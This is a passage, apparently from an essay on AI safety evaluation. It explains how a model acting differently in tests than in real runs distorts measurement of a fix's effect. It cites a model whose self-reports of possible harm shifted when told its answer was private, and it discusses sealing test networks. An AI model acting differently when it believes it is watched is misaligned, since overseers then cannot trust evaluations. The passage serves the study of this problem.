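The edit appears to have prevented nearly half the harm, although it fixed nothing. If L instead acted harmfully more often in tests, with the 10% and 60% reversed, harm would rise from 35% to 50%, and the same edit would seem dangerous.

The engineer could ask L whether the run is a test and compare only runs with the same answer. But the answer may not be reliable. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm, it answered yes 13% of the time. The rate rose to 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note.

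Restarting the model from the real record, as Anthropic did, is better than reconstructing the whole scenario because the model sees the history that led to the harm. But in longer reruns, another model has to invent the tool results, and any harmful actions already in the history may make further harmful actions more likely.

The problem is smaller for components whose contracts an engineer can check without the model. For example, an engineer can find out whether a test network is sealed by trying every route out of it, and the answer doesn't depend on what Claude thinks is going on.
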